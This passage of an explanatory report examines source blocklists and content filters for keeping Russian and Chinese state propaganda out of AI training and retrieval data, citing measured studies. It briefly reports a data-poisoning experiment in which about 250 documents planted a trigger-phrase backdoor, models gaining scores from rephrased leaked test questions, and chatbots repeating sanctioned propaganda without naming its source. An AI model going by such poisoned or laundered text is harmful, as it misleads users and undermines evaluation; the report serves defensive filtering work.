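Investigators can also look for shared infrastructure. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) found that 14 news sites used the same Google advertising code as TigerWeb's own website. Older sites in the network shared an account on Google Analytics, which measures visits. The old and new sites also fetched their articles through an identical internal interface. For CopyCop, Recorded Future relied on shared servers and on 43 throwaway email addresses that the operators used to register groups of French sites.

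A shared advertising code is stronger evidence that sites are related than a shared IP address. The code ties a site to an account that receives money, so unrelated sites are unlikely to share one, but a hosting company may put many customers on one machine. Most of CopyCop's American sites also sat behind Cloudflare, a service that hides the real server's address. Registration records can be false or anonymous. Journalists who looked for "Jiří Novák", the registered owner of `42tcen.cz`, could not find him at the address he had given.

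Investigators rarely measure how often they wrongly link two sites to the same operator. Recorded Future, for example, expresses its confidence in phrases such as "almost certainly". Blocklist compilers should therefore look for two independent signs, such as a shared advertising code and a common template, before concluding that two sites have the same operator.

Better measurements exist for methods based on links. Carragher and colleagues trained programs to recognise unreliable news sites from the links to and from each site. Their best program classified 96% of a standard set of 137 domains correctly. On a larger and more varied set of 3,211 domains, the best accuracy was 84%.

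They then used links to search for sites that were not yet on any list:

1. They started with 1,179 known unreliable domains and found 270 websites that linked heavily to at least three of them.
2. They collected the other sites to which those 270 linked most often, about 11,600 in all.
3. They used trained classifiers to keep only those that looked like unreliable, politically extreme news sites. This left about 2,000.

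Two people checked a sample of 200 of the 2,000 sites. They judged that 47% frequently published misinformation and 42% were not news sites. Among the news sites, 83% were unreliable. The method is useful for suggesting candidates, but a developer who added all 2,000 to a blocklist without review would probably list more than 1,000 by mistake.

The method is also poorly suited to finding new addresses. The researchers excluded any domain with fewer than 10,000 incoming links, mainly to remove dead sites, and a mirror that opened last week will rarely have that many. When the method does find an unreliable site, it doesn't show who runs the site. The sites it finds also resemble those on the starting list. About 80% of the sites in the sample were American.

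Matching page text can identify a mirror on the day it opens. All the RT Deutsch mirrors carried identical content, so someone compiling a blocklist could find them by searching for distinctive sentences from a known site. Page layout can also reveal related sites. VIGINUM connected two groups of Portal Kombat sites through their nearly identical design, and found that the names in one group followed a fixed pattern ending in `-news.ru`.

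Text matching misses sites that write new material, as 42TČen now does, and works poorly on translations and on articles that a language model has rewritten. It also flags third-party sites that have only reprinted an article, so a match justifies investigating a site but not listing it. None of the investigations of RT, Pravda or CopyCop gives an accuracy figure for text matching. A compiler can estimate one by hiding some known mirrors from the software and counting how many it finds.

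### Whether moving costs the operator readers

A blocklist might still do some good by forcing a publisher to move to a new domain. A new domain starts with no incoming links, search rank or regular visitors, so the publisher could lose part of its audience with each move.

The RT Deutsch figures are consistent with this. The original site had 3.5 million unique visitors in December 2021. In December 2024, the mirrors reachable through the three largest providers averaged about 45,000 each, and all the mirrors together had about a third of the original total. The real loss may be larger, because anyone who used two mirrors is counted twice. But social media platforms also restricted RT's accounts after the ban, and interest in the outlet may have changed over three years, so the comparison can't show how much of the fall came from the new addresses.

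Common Crawl was also slow to archive `news-pravda.com`, doing so in quantity only about six months after the operators registered the domain. DFRLab suggests that the crawler had by then begun to treat the site as more valuable. Moving to a new domain may therefore delay a publisher's entry into training data by several months, which gives blocklist compilers time to find the new address.

Older domains also tend to collect links. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* counted 1,907 links from Wikipedia to 162 of the network's sites. The largest share went to `crimea-news.com`, the network's earliest site. This is weak evidence about how much a site loses by changing domains, because `crimea-news.com` has had more than a decade to collect links and covers subjects that Wikipedia's Russian and Ukrainian editions discuss at length.

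Operators can recover some of what they lose by redirecting visitors and announcing new addresses, as RT does. They can also create links artificially. Carragher and colleagues found that less reliable sites tended to get a larger share of their links from free blogs, a common sign of link-building schemes. Some operators don't depend on search rank. CopyCop's AI-written articles attracted little or no attention on social media in the month after the network registered its 120 sites in May 2024, but by 2025 its targeted stories regularly reached large audiences because sympathetic influencers shared them.

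New sites may also be built to influence chatbots. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The company planned about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, to influence search results and chatbots. It also planned sites that resembled Wikipedia, and at least three went online before their hosting provider blocked them. When a host removes a site, this protects every chatbot, not only the products that use a particular blocklist.

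Search rank offers the least protection in a data void. A new mirror would normally appear far below established newspapers, but if no newspaper covers the subject, it may be the first result. The Global Disinformation Index proposes a dynamic exclusion list for this problem, which its maintainers would update as they identify new sites. New sites would be listed sooner, but one that answers a question nobody else has covered could still reach users on its first day.

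## Reprints, aggregators and laundered text

RT owns its mirror domains, so blocking one removes only RT's content. A reprint puts the same article on a site with a different owner, often among thousands of pages that nobody wants to exclude. Blocking that site removes those pages too, but leaving it off the blocklist lets the article through. The problem is largest with aggregators, which republish articles from many publishers.

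Researchers call it laundering when a publisher's text or claims pass through other sites and their origin no longer shows. Many sites that copy RT may just want free articles that attract visitors, although the word "laundering" suggests a plan. Whatever the motive, a filter's results depend on how many sites carry the text and how much else is on them.

### Tracing 1,547 RT articles

Schafer, Benzoni and colleagues searched the web for copies of 1,547 articles that RT published in English in 2023 (*The Russian Propaganda Nesting Doll*, 2024). Of these, 490 were opinion pieces, which suit such a search because they are long and have distinctive headlines. The rest had "Zelensky" or "NATO" in the headline.

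The team used its own tool, the Information Laundromat, which submits an article to four search engines, a news database and a plagiarism checker, then scores each result from 0% to 100% by how much text it shares with the original. The researchers searched once as if from the United States and once as if from Belgium, which produced more than 60,000 addresses on about 3,600 domains. They averaged the scores for each domain, dropped every domain below 60% and required more than one matching page from domains between 60% and 80%. After they removed five false matches by hand, 386 domains remained. They estimate that a closer check would remove at most 20 or so more, which would put precision at about 95%.

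The Belgian searches found 321 of the 386 domains but never RT's own site, which the EU has banned. The search engines had evidently blocked that domain, but Belgian users could still find the articles elsewhere. The same thing happened in January 2023, when the researchers searched Bing from inside the EU for an RT article about Edward Snowden. The original was missing, and the top three results were copies. One was on a supposed local news site for Little Rock, Arkansas, under the name of an invented reporter. Software seems to have reworded that copy, because "classified materials" had become "delicate supplies".

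The sites with copies had little in common:

| Type of site | Example | What else a rule for the domain would remove |
|---|---|---|
| RT mirror | `swentr.site` | Nothing |
| Content network | `bignewsnetwork.com` | Stories copied from other news sources |
| Special-interest site | `manstuffnews.com` | Pages on sports, grilling and cars |
| Religious site | `onevoice4jesusministries.com` | Almost everything, since RT's text seems to be an exception there |
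| Foreign broadcaster | `mtv.com.lb` (Lebanon) | The channel's own news and entertainment |
| Social platform | `reddit.com` | The posts of millions of users |

Over-blocking does less harm on some of these sites than on others. Most of what a content network carries also exists on the sites it copied from, so blocking the network removes little unique text from a training set, as long as the crawl includes the originals. Blocking a broadcaster removes reporting that may exist nowhere else. A count of over-blocked pages doesn't measure this difference, so a developer should also check how much of a site's other material is original.

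Reddit has banned links to RT. Users got around the ban by linking to `swentr.site` or to sites that had copied RT's articles, and Google showed those Reddit posts in its results. YouTube has banned RT's channels, but the researchers found more than a hundred videos there in which a synthetic voice read out RT articles.

RT was credited clearly in some copies, but only in the last line of others, or not at all. Zero Hedge, a financial blog, republished an RT column about the Pentagon's accounts without clear attribution. The columnist's name linked to a copy on another blog, where the name linked to `swentr.site`. A rule for `rt.com` would match none of these three addresses.

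Zero Hedge and X are not among the 386 domains because their average scores were too low, although the researchers confirmed by hand that both carried RT's text. Averaging by domain tends to leave out sites that mix close copies with other material, which are the hardest sites for a blocklist to handle. A developer who repeats the exercise should keep the score for each page.

The count is also low because the tool read only the first 40 results from each search engine and often misses translations and heavily rewritten copies. Search results show which copies people are likely to find, so the 386 domains are a reasonable starting point for a retrieval list. But a crawler collects pages regardless of search rank, so a developer filtering training data should expect copies on many more sites.

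### Big News Network and Shafaqna

The Alliance for Securing Democracy (2024), which had helped build the tool, ran newly published RT articles through it in September and October 2024. Of the 20 domains with the most copies of RT's English articles, 17 had already appeared in the May report. Lists of reposting sites may therefore go out of date more slowly than lists of mirrors, because the operator of an unblocked site has no reason to change its address. One of the three new domains, `rurtnews.com`, was a mirror registered in April 2024.

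A list made for one language was much less useful for another. Most of the domains that carried articles from RT en Español were new to the researchers. The third most frequent domain was El Universal, a Venezuelan daily with more than five million followers on X. Blocking it to exclude the RT articles would also remove the rest of a national newspaper.

Big News Network came first on the English list. Its main site carried nearly 600 RT articles in the two months. The company also runs more than 500 sites that look like local, regional or national newspapers, such as the Chicago Chronicle and the Irish Sun. Each has its own domain, so anyone compiling a blocklist has to find them one by one, as with CopyCop's sites.

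The tool found 472 of these copies on Bing, 393 on DuckDuckGo and 69 on Google, so a developer should test a retrieval list with the search service that the chatbot uses. Most of the copies cited RT as their source. Instead of blocking the whole network, software could read the credit line, remove those articles and keep the rest.

Shafaqna, an aggregator that claims to represent the interests of Shia Muslims, is easier to block. It puts its national editions on subdomains such as `spain.shafaqna.com` and `southafrica.shafaqna.com`, so one rule for `shafaqna.com` covers them all. That rule would also remove its religious news. Its German edition shows only snippets of RT Deutsch articles and links to RT's own domain for the full text. If RT's domain is also on the blocklist, retrieval software that checks every address before opening it would let the model read only the snippet.

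That finding comes from a study of RT Deutsch that the Alliance for Securing Democracy published just before Germany's election in February 2025. The researchers randomly sampled 445 articles from 2024 and found likely copies or citations on 148 domains, only 24 of which appeared ten or more times. Four of the 24 were Pravda network addresses under `news-pravda.com`, and seven were podcast sites with audio versions of RT Deutsch articles. A text-only crawler would get little from the podcast sites, but a developer who transcribes podcasts for training would get whole articles.

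The other 124 domains appeared fewer than ten times each. Blocklisting one of these sites makes sense if it publishes little besides copied text. If it has one RT article among thousands of other pages, blocklisting it removes all those pages to exclude a single article.

### Official phrasing in Chinese training data

Copied text also gets into training data in bulk. In *State media control influences large language models*, a 2026 article in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues measured how much Chinese government text is in CulturaX, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl. They compared all 189 million Chinese-language pages in CulturaX with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: about 423,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's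 political thought.

The comparison breaks every text into sequences of five consecutive words and counts how many sequences two texts share. It then adjusts for length with a standard measure called cosine similarity. In the simple case where no sequence repeats within a text, the formula is:

similarity = *s* / √(*a* × *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of sequences in the two texts, and *s* is the number they share. The result runs from 0 (no shared sequences) to 1 (identical sequences). The researchers counted two texts as a match if they scored 0.2 or above.

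The threshold of 0.2 allows for the menus, advertisements and other stories that web pages also contain. If a complete state article makes up 500 of a page's 2,500 sequences, the similarity between the article and the page is only 0.45. If the page had 12,500 sequences, the similarity would be exactly 0.2. A threshold near 1 would have missed most reprints of this kind. The drawback of the low threshold is that two texts of 500 sequences each will match if they share only 100.

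Two research assistants checked the method on a sample of pairs. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 86% involved copying, either from each other or from a third text, and the other put the figure at 95%. When two texts share five-word sequences at this rate, the cause is therefore usually copying rather than chance.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Chinese pages in CulturaX that matched | 3.1 million (1.64%) |
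| Matched pages on a known government or news domain | 12.2% |
| All Chinese pages on a known government or news domain | 7.64% |

CulturaX's makers had already run ordinary deduplication, which had not solved the problem. Between 3% and 24% of the pages that mentioned particular Chinese leaders or political institutions matched, depending on the term, compared with 1.64% of pages overall. A model therefore learns about those subjects from a much more one-sided set of pages than the overall figure would indicate.

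Waight and colleagues searched page addresses for the Chinese government's `gov.cn` ending and for 3,054 domains of mainland news sites. Their results give a rough idea of what a source blocklist could do. A blocklist made from the same domains would have caught about 12% of the matching pages and removed 7.64% of all the Chinese text pages. Matching pages made up 1.64% of all the Chinese text pages, which implies a precision of about 2.6% (12.2% of 1.64%, divided by 7.64%), or one matching page in every 38 removed.

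This is an estimate of what a list would catch, because nobody ran one and measured the result. The researchers probably missed some government and news sites, so the true share may be higher than 12%. The calculation also excludes some pages because they had no usable address. A developer who wanted to exclude government sites regardless of what they publish would consider far more of the removals correct.

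A more basic problem is that a match doesn't necessarily mean a page is a reprint. Most matching pages share only some passages with a state article. Standard phrases about the party and its leaders also appear in many kinds of documents in China, and the researchers think official phrasing probably enters the dataset more often this way than through direct copying of scripted articles. A company notice that repeats a party slogan counts as a match, but few developers would call it a reprint, and some wouldn't want to remove it.

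The text had spread across a very large number of sites. The ten host names with the most matches had about 21,400 between them, or 0.7% of the total. Three of the ten were commercial sites belonging to a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a service for reading novels. Starting with the sites that have the most matches would therefore achieve very little here, although it worked well when Penedo and colleagues looked for mistakes in a list of pornography sites.

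### How much the remaining copies matter

A list that caught 12% of the 3.1 million matching pages would leave about 2.7 million. Whether that is too many depends on how strongly such text affects a model. Waight and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained on very little Chinese. They trained separate copies further on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics, or ordinary pages from CulturaX. They then asked 144 questions about China in Chinese, and another model judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer. A result of 50% would mean no change.

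After 6,400 scripted articles, the new answer was more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also pushed the answers in the government's favour, but less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, for example, the original model said it was, but after 64,000 scripted articles the model said China was a democracy.

The figure of 6,400 is about 0.2% of the matching pages in CulturaX, but the experiment doesn't show that a filter must catch 99.8% of them. Scripted news made up all of the additional training text in the experiment, whereas matching pages are about one in 61 in CulturaX. The articles also came late in the model's training, when new text tends to have more influence, and its earlier training included little Chinese text to offset them. The researchers present the result as a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely the experiment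 resembles commercial training.

Their evidence on commercial models is less direct. When the researchers gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first half of distinctive official phrases, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them nearly word for word. This suggests that whatever filters the companies used had let such text through. In another test, nine assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75% of the time on questions about China, against 53% on other questions. State media may explain some of this gap, but so might ordinary Chinese writing, which could be more favourable to China than English writing.

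None of these studies trained the same model twice, once on the full dataset and once without the pages a list removes, which would be the most useful experiment for someone deciding on a blocklist.

If an article has one original and four reprints, blocking the original publisher cuts the copies in the training data from five to four, which may make a model slightly less likely to memorise the text. In retrieval, the same block may have no effect, because a chatbot needs to find only one copy.

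In the October 2025 experiment, about 250 malicious documents were enough to teach models of every size tested to write gibberish when a prompt contained a secret trigger phrase. No other training text taught the models to respond to that phrase differently, so the experiment doesn't show how much propaganda would have to get past a blocklist to have an effect. It does give good reason to worry about sabotage, where a blocklist that misses 1% of an attacker's pages could fail completely.

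### Claims from a sanctioned foundation

A chatbot that retrieves web pages can itself launder a claim by repeating it without naming the source. The British think tank Demos tested this with material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary company, set it up in 2021. The United States and the European Union have sanctioned it.

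*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes how researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI. They took 50 false or propagandistic claims from ten of the foundation's articles, wrote prompts about them in English, French and German, and collected 3,000 answers.

| What the answer did | Share |
|---|---|
| Endorsed the claim, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate | 16.6% |
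| Discussed the topic without revealing that the source was under sanctions | 30.9% |
| Rejected or debunked the claim in some way | 52% |

The middle group best fits the definition of laundering, because a reader of those answers would have no reason to suspect the source. The first group includes more extreme failures. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence that processed human flesh was reaching Ukrainian army warehouses and shops.

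Blocking the foundation's own domain would have kept that article from the model, but it might not have kept out the claim. Miller (2026), the report's lead author, writes in the summary *AI Manipulation* that the answers cited the operation's material through 437 different links across a group of sites that reinforced one another. Miller calls this "synthetic laundering" because it makes one source look like many. It could mislead a model that checks a claim by looking for agreement between sites. Someone compiling a blocklist from the name on the sanctions list would also have to find the rest of the group and decide whether each site belongs to the operation or has only reprinted its material.

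A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, objects that the study's prompts were leading and that the researchers never checked whether the models had found the claims online or remembered them from training. The second objection matters for blocklists because a retrieval list can't remove anything a model has memorised. Citations show that the models found at least some of the material on the web. A tester could distinguish retrieval from memorisation by repeating the questions with web search turned off.

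The post also disputes one piece of evidence that the sites were built to attract AI systems. Miller reports that 98% of the pages audited placed no limit on how much text AI crawlers could extract. But a common WordPress plugin applies this setting by default, and flyingpenguin found it on Demos's own page about the report. This weakens the argument about the operators' intentions, though it doesn't affect the finding that the models used the sites.

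OpenAI replied that the GPT model in the test had since been retired. GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2 are small models, so the percentages may be too high for the best current models, but the test still shows how this kind of failure happens.

Front organisations also do the reverse and copy text from respectable publishers. OpenAI (2026) described an influence campaign that promoted the International Burke Institute, a website that claimed to be a community of experts including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI examined 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name.

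A source blocklist suits a site like this because the operator is the problem and most of the articles may be harmless. Text matching could wrongly flag the original publishers if a compiler used the institute's articles as reference texts. The compiler should therefore find out which version of an article appeared first before listing a site for reprinting it.

### Leaked test answers

Reprints are easier to study using leaked answers to AI tests than using propaganda, because the tester knows exactly what the model should not find and can measure a blocklist's effect as a change in the model's score. Leaked answers also spread much as propaganda does, from dataset hosts to forums and other sites.

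Accuracy fell when Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, which shows that blocking a single host can make a real difference. The correct answers that remained are harder to interpret, since a model could have worked them out, remembered them from training or found a copy on another site. The same is true of the problems that Claude Opus 4.6 still solved after Anthropic updated its blocklist.

Running the questions under three conditions would narrow down how many correct answers come from copies the blocklist missed. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 affected questions right without web access, 60 with unrestricted search and 45 with search and a blocklist. Search added 30 correct answers, and the blocklist removed 15 of them. The other 15 came either from honest research or from copies the list missed, and a reviewer would have to read the pages the model opened for those questions to tell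 which.

Some of the 15 lost answers in this test could be due to over-blocking, because a host such as Hugging Face also carries datasets that a researcher might legitimately consult. The reviewer should check what the blocked pages contained before attributing the whole drop to the removal of leaked answers.

People who write tests can replace a question once its answer has leaked, but a developer who wants to exclude RT has no control over what RT publishes or who copies it.

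## Filtering by the text of the page

A blocklist entry for `rt.com` doesn't block a copy of an RT article on a Lebanese broadcaster's site, but a content filter can. A content filter also works on sites nobody has listed, and it can remove one page while keeping the rest of the site. Developers mainly filter content with word lists, trained classifiers and near-duplicate matching.

### Word lists

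A word-list filter searches the text of each page for the listed words and phrases and removes the page if it finds enough of them. This can catch a new pornography site on its first day, even if nothing in the address is suspicious. It is much less useful against propaganda that reads like ordinary news.

The number of matches needed to remove a page matters as much as the choice of words. C4, a widely used dataset made from Common Crawl, dropped a page for a single match. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that C4's word list was originally meant to keep offensive words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. The list includes "sex", so C4 dropped a page of health advice if it used the word even once. Gold and colleagues instead limited the proportion of profane words, which keeps a long page with one swear word.

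### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from pages that people or a language model have labeled as wanted or unwanted. Training adjusts the classifier until its scores fit those labels. The classifier gives each new page a score, usually from 0 to 1, and the developer chooses the score above which to remove pages. A lower threshold removes more unwanted pages but also more wanted ones. Many classifiers can process only a short text at once, so software divides a long page into pieces and may remove the whole page if any piece scores above the threshold.

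A classifier considers how words occur together, so it can catch an unwanted page that contains no listed word and keep a medical page that contains several. But it works best on pages that resemble its training examples. When Arnett and colleagues tried a classifier built for modern web text on historical documents, it gave higher scores to text with many capital letters and seemed overly sensitive to words such as "fear" and "army". Oversensitivity to such words could cause a classifier to remove a lot of ordinary war reporting.

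Precision can be very low when the unwanted material is rare. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a check of 975 web documents that a classifier had rated severely harmful. Only 2.7% were confirmed as severe, and 61% were found to be harmless, including domain registration records, safety data sheets and source code. This error rate was tolerable because the pipeline added comments to flagged documents instead of deleting them.

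### Near-duplicate matching

Near-duplicate matching compares pages with reference texts, such as articles collected from blocked sites. It counts shared word sequences, as the study of Chinese state media did. A common score, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct shared sequences by the total number of distinct sequences across both texts. Researchers often use sequences of five to thirteen words, but three-word sequences are enough for a short example.

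Suppose a blocked site publishes this sentence:

*Officials closed the town's water plant on Tuesday after saboteurs poisoned the reservoir.*

It has 13 words and therefore 11 three-word sequences, starting with "officials closed the" and "closed the town's". Three other sites then publish these sentences:

- **Reprint:** *Officials closed the town's water plant on Monday after saboteurs poisoned the reservoir.*
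- **Paraphrase:** *The municipal waterworks shut on Tuesday because attackers had put poison in its reservoir.*
- **Denial:** *Police found no evidence for a claim that officials closed the town's water plant on Tuesday after saboteurs poisoned the reservoir.*

The reprint changes one word, which replaces the three sequences containing it with three new ones. The two sentences therefore share 8 of the 14 different sequences between them.

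| Sentence | Shared sequences | Different sequences in both texts | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprint | 8 | 14 | 0.57 |
| Paraphrase | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Denial | 11 | 19 | 0.58 |

Any threshold low enough to catch the reprint also removes the denial, and no threshold above zero catches the paraphrase.

Comparing every page in a crawl with every reference text would take too long. Software can instead use MinHash, a technique that reduces each text to a short list of numbers, chosen so that similar texts tend to share many of them. The software then compares only the texts whose numbers match.

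Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, tested ways of matching reprinted news on 27,210 historical news-wire articles containing 122,876 pairs of duplicates. The best methods, which used neural networks to compare the articles, significantly outperformed both hashing and counting shared sequences. One of them converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. This method removed duplicates from 10 million articles within hours on a single graphics chip.

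Matching is the most direct remedy for reprints, because it could remove CGTN's press release from PR Newswire and keep the site's other announcements.

### A biology filter with 6,178 terms

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed public tests of content filtering, examined whether removing text about dangerous viruses and related subjects would keep a model from learning about them. It used published research as a relatively harmless stand-in for information that could help someone make a biological weapon.

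They built their word list in four steps:

1. They took 15,231 scientific papers on the unwanted subjects.
2. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, extracted scientific terms from each paper that were unlikely to appear in general text.
3. The same model checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own.
4. The researchers kept a term only if the unwanted papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled papers.

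This left 6,178 terms, ranging from "phlebovirus" to "bioinformatics". The filter flagged a document if it contained at least two of them.

| Test set | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them | 98% | 58% |
| The same documents plus ordinary web pages | 98% | 44% |

The second recall figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the list had already flagged every web page in that set and so could not miss any. Nobody measured how many unwanted web pages the list had failed to flag. Precision on web text was also much lower than 44%. Llama labelled about 75,000 of the flagged web pages and put only 11% in the unwanted category.

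To reduce these mistakes, the researchers trained a classifier on about 198,000 documents and ran it only on documents the list had flagged. They set a low threshold for removal, 0.0105. In the last stage of training, which uses higher-quality text, the list alone removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%, and raising the threshold to 0.5 reduced it to 2.02%.

The classifier still made some odd removals even at its lower threshold, including a report on oil prices during the pandemic, an article about a cancelled college basketball tournament and a programmer's question about disguising code. The researchers didn't measure precision on the full training data because labelling enough of it would have been too much work.

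They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered data. One biology test showed the model all four answers together, while the other scored each answer separately, which makes it harder to guess by comparing answers. Random guessing would score 25% on either test.

| Filter in the main stage | Filter in the last stage | Biology, answers together | Biology, answers separate | General ability |
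|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List | List | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

After filtering, the models scored at about the level of guessing on the harder test of the unwanted subjects. Their average score on four tests of general ability fell by about half a point at most. Some averages rose slightly, which may be due to chance because the models were trained separately.

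The filtered models also still showed comparatively little of the unwanted knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. But they could use an answer when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing it, so retrieval still needs its own filter.

The results may not apply to all propaganda. The researchers suspect that filtering works well for precise facts found in few documents and less well for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text. It may therefore work better against a false report about one village than against a favourable tone towards a government.

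*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also found little measurable harm from heavy over-blocking. Its keyword filter for text about AI flagged 9.30% of the main training data, and the resulting models scored comparably on general tests. The researchers still consider the filter too imprecise for production use.

### Whose text the filters remove

General tests don't show whether a filter has removed much of the writing by or about a particular group. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the word list and found that the list had disproportionately removed text about minorities and text in African American English. It also removed non-pornographic writing by LGBTQ+ people and sex educators.

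Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets. They found that developers had become less open about their filters. Ten of the models they listed, including GPT-4 and Claude, had no description of a filter for harmful text.

They also tested seven filters on five Common Crawl samples of about 103,000 English documents each. They used Wikidata, a public database, to look up the gender and origin of the people named in the text, and counted how many of these mentions each filter would remove. Their "post-colonial" group includes ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

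| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list, as in C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hate word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| fastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
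| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The five filters for harmful text removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, apart from one tie. Some of this gap may be intended, because the most common occupation among the Western women removed was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common in the unfiltered text. The test covers only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry.

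The two similarity-based filters removed more mentions of men but were poor at finding harmful text, so a developer can't rely on a quality filter to remove harmful pages. The Wikipedia version kept more than 90% of the sentences the other filters had flagged, and the Reddit version kept 69%.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) audited two word lists, two classifiers and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's prompts and answers. The sexual word list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5% for cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. All three guardrails showed gaps in the same direction, but the hate word list flagged mentions of transgender people less often than mentions of cisgender people.

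These percentages don't show how much text a developer would lose, because the comparison included only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. Some groups were also small. The sexual word list flagged 99.3% of Central American mentions, but a region needed only 50 sentences to be included, so a few repeated advertisements could have a large effect.

Two linguistics students then reviewed 500 sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. For example, one classifier had flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these percentages don't measure the filters' overall precision. The students disagreed with each other about 15% of the time.

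The audit found that filters for hate and sexual content mostly don't flag political content. None of the four filters flagged a sentence that accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to gain voters, though all three guardrails did. A developer can't assume that a standard toxicity filter will exclude propaganda.

No comparable test of a source blocklist seems to exist. Stranisci and Hardmeier listed address blocklists in their survey but left them out of the benchmark, and the 2026 audit didn't include one either. Penedo and colleagues inspected the domains with the most matches but didn't compare social groups. Arnett and colleagues warned that address blocklists might remove LGBTQ+ text, but one of the two studies they cited, the C4 audit, tested a word list instead.

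*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) grouped websites by how their owners described themselves on "about" pages, then compared which groups' pages each quality and language filter removed. A developer could adapt this method for a source blocklist, which it would suit well because it works with whole websites.

### Rewritten and translated copies

A language model can reword an article in seconds, which removes most of the sequences that matching relies on. Researchers have measured this on several kinds of text. *ARB* (2026) compared human texts with versions that language models had rewritten, and *Project Alexandria* (2025) converted scientific papers into structured lists of facts. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) looked for training examples that restated programming problems from two tests.

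| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *ARB* | Overlap in individual words | 0.46 |
| *Project Alexandria* | Overlap in five-word sequences, with Gemini 1.5 Flash | Below 0.03 |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | Equivalent problems removed by MinHash and 13-word matching | 0.09% and 0.00% |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | Equivalent problems removed by the best single method | 6.5% and 0.27% |

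For two texts of equal length, a Jaccard overlap of 0.03 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.06. The study of Chinese state media counted a match only at 0.2 or above, so it would have missed rewrites like these. But none of the experiments used news from a blocked site, and two programming problems can be equivalent without being paraphrases of each other. A developer could get a more relevant figure by having a model reword known articles and counting how many the filter still catches.

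A model can still learn from text that a matching filter misses. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, 2023) had a language model reword exam questions until matching no longer detected them. A Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters scored 54.8% on the original exam before training on the reworded questions and 85.9% afterward. Training on Chinese translations instead raised the score to 80.9%. These gains are larger than a single reworded article would produce, because the models went through the questions 16 times.

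Embeddings can find many of the copies that word matching misses, but they also pick up unrelated texts on the same subject. In the programming study, only 60% to 85% of the pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were equivalent. Yang and colleagues therefore used embeddings to find likely matches and a stronger language model to compare each pair. This second check also makes mistakes. When Spiesberger and colleagues compared a similar system with human labels, it wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-matches but missed 30.4% of one type of match.

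Translations are harder to catch, because only embedding models trained on several languages can match a text with its translation. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a training dataset in 36 languages, avoided this problem by checking the English documents for leaked test questions before translating them. That isn't possible when a propaganda network translates its articles before a crawler collects them. A developer could translate suspicious pages back into English and compare them with the original articles, but this would require much more computing, and the new translation might use different words from the original.

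### Quotation and criticism

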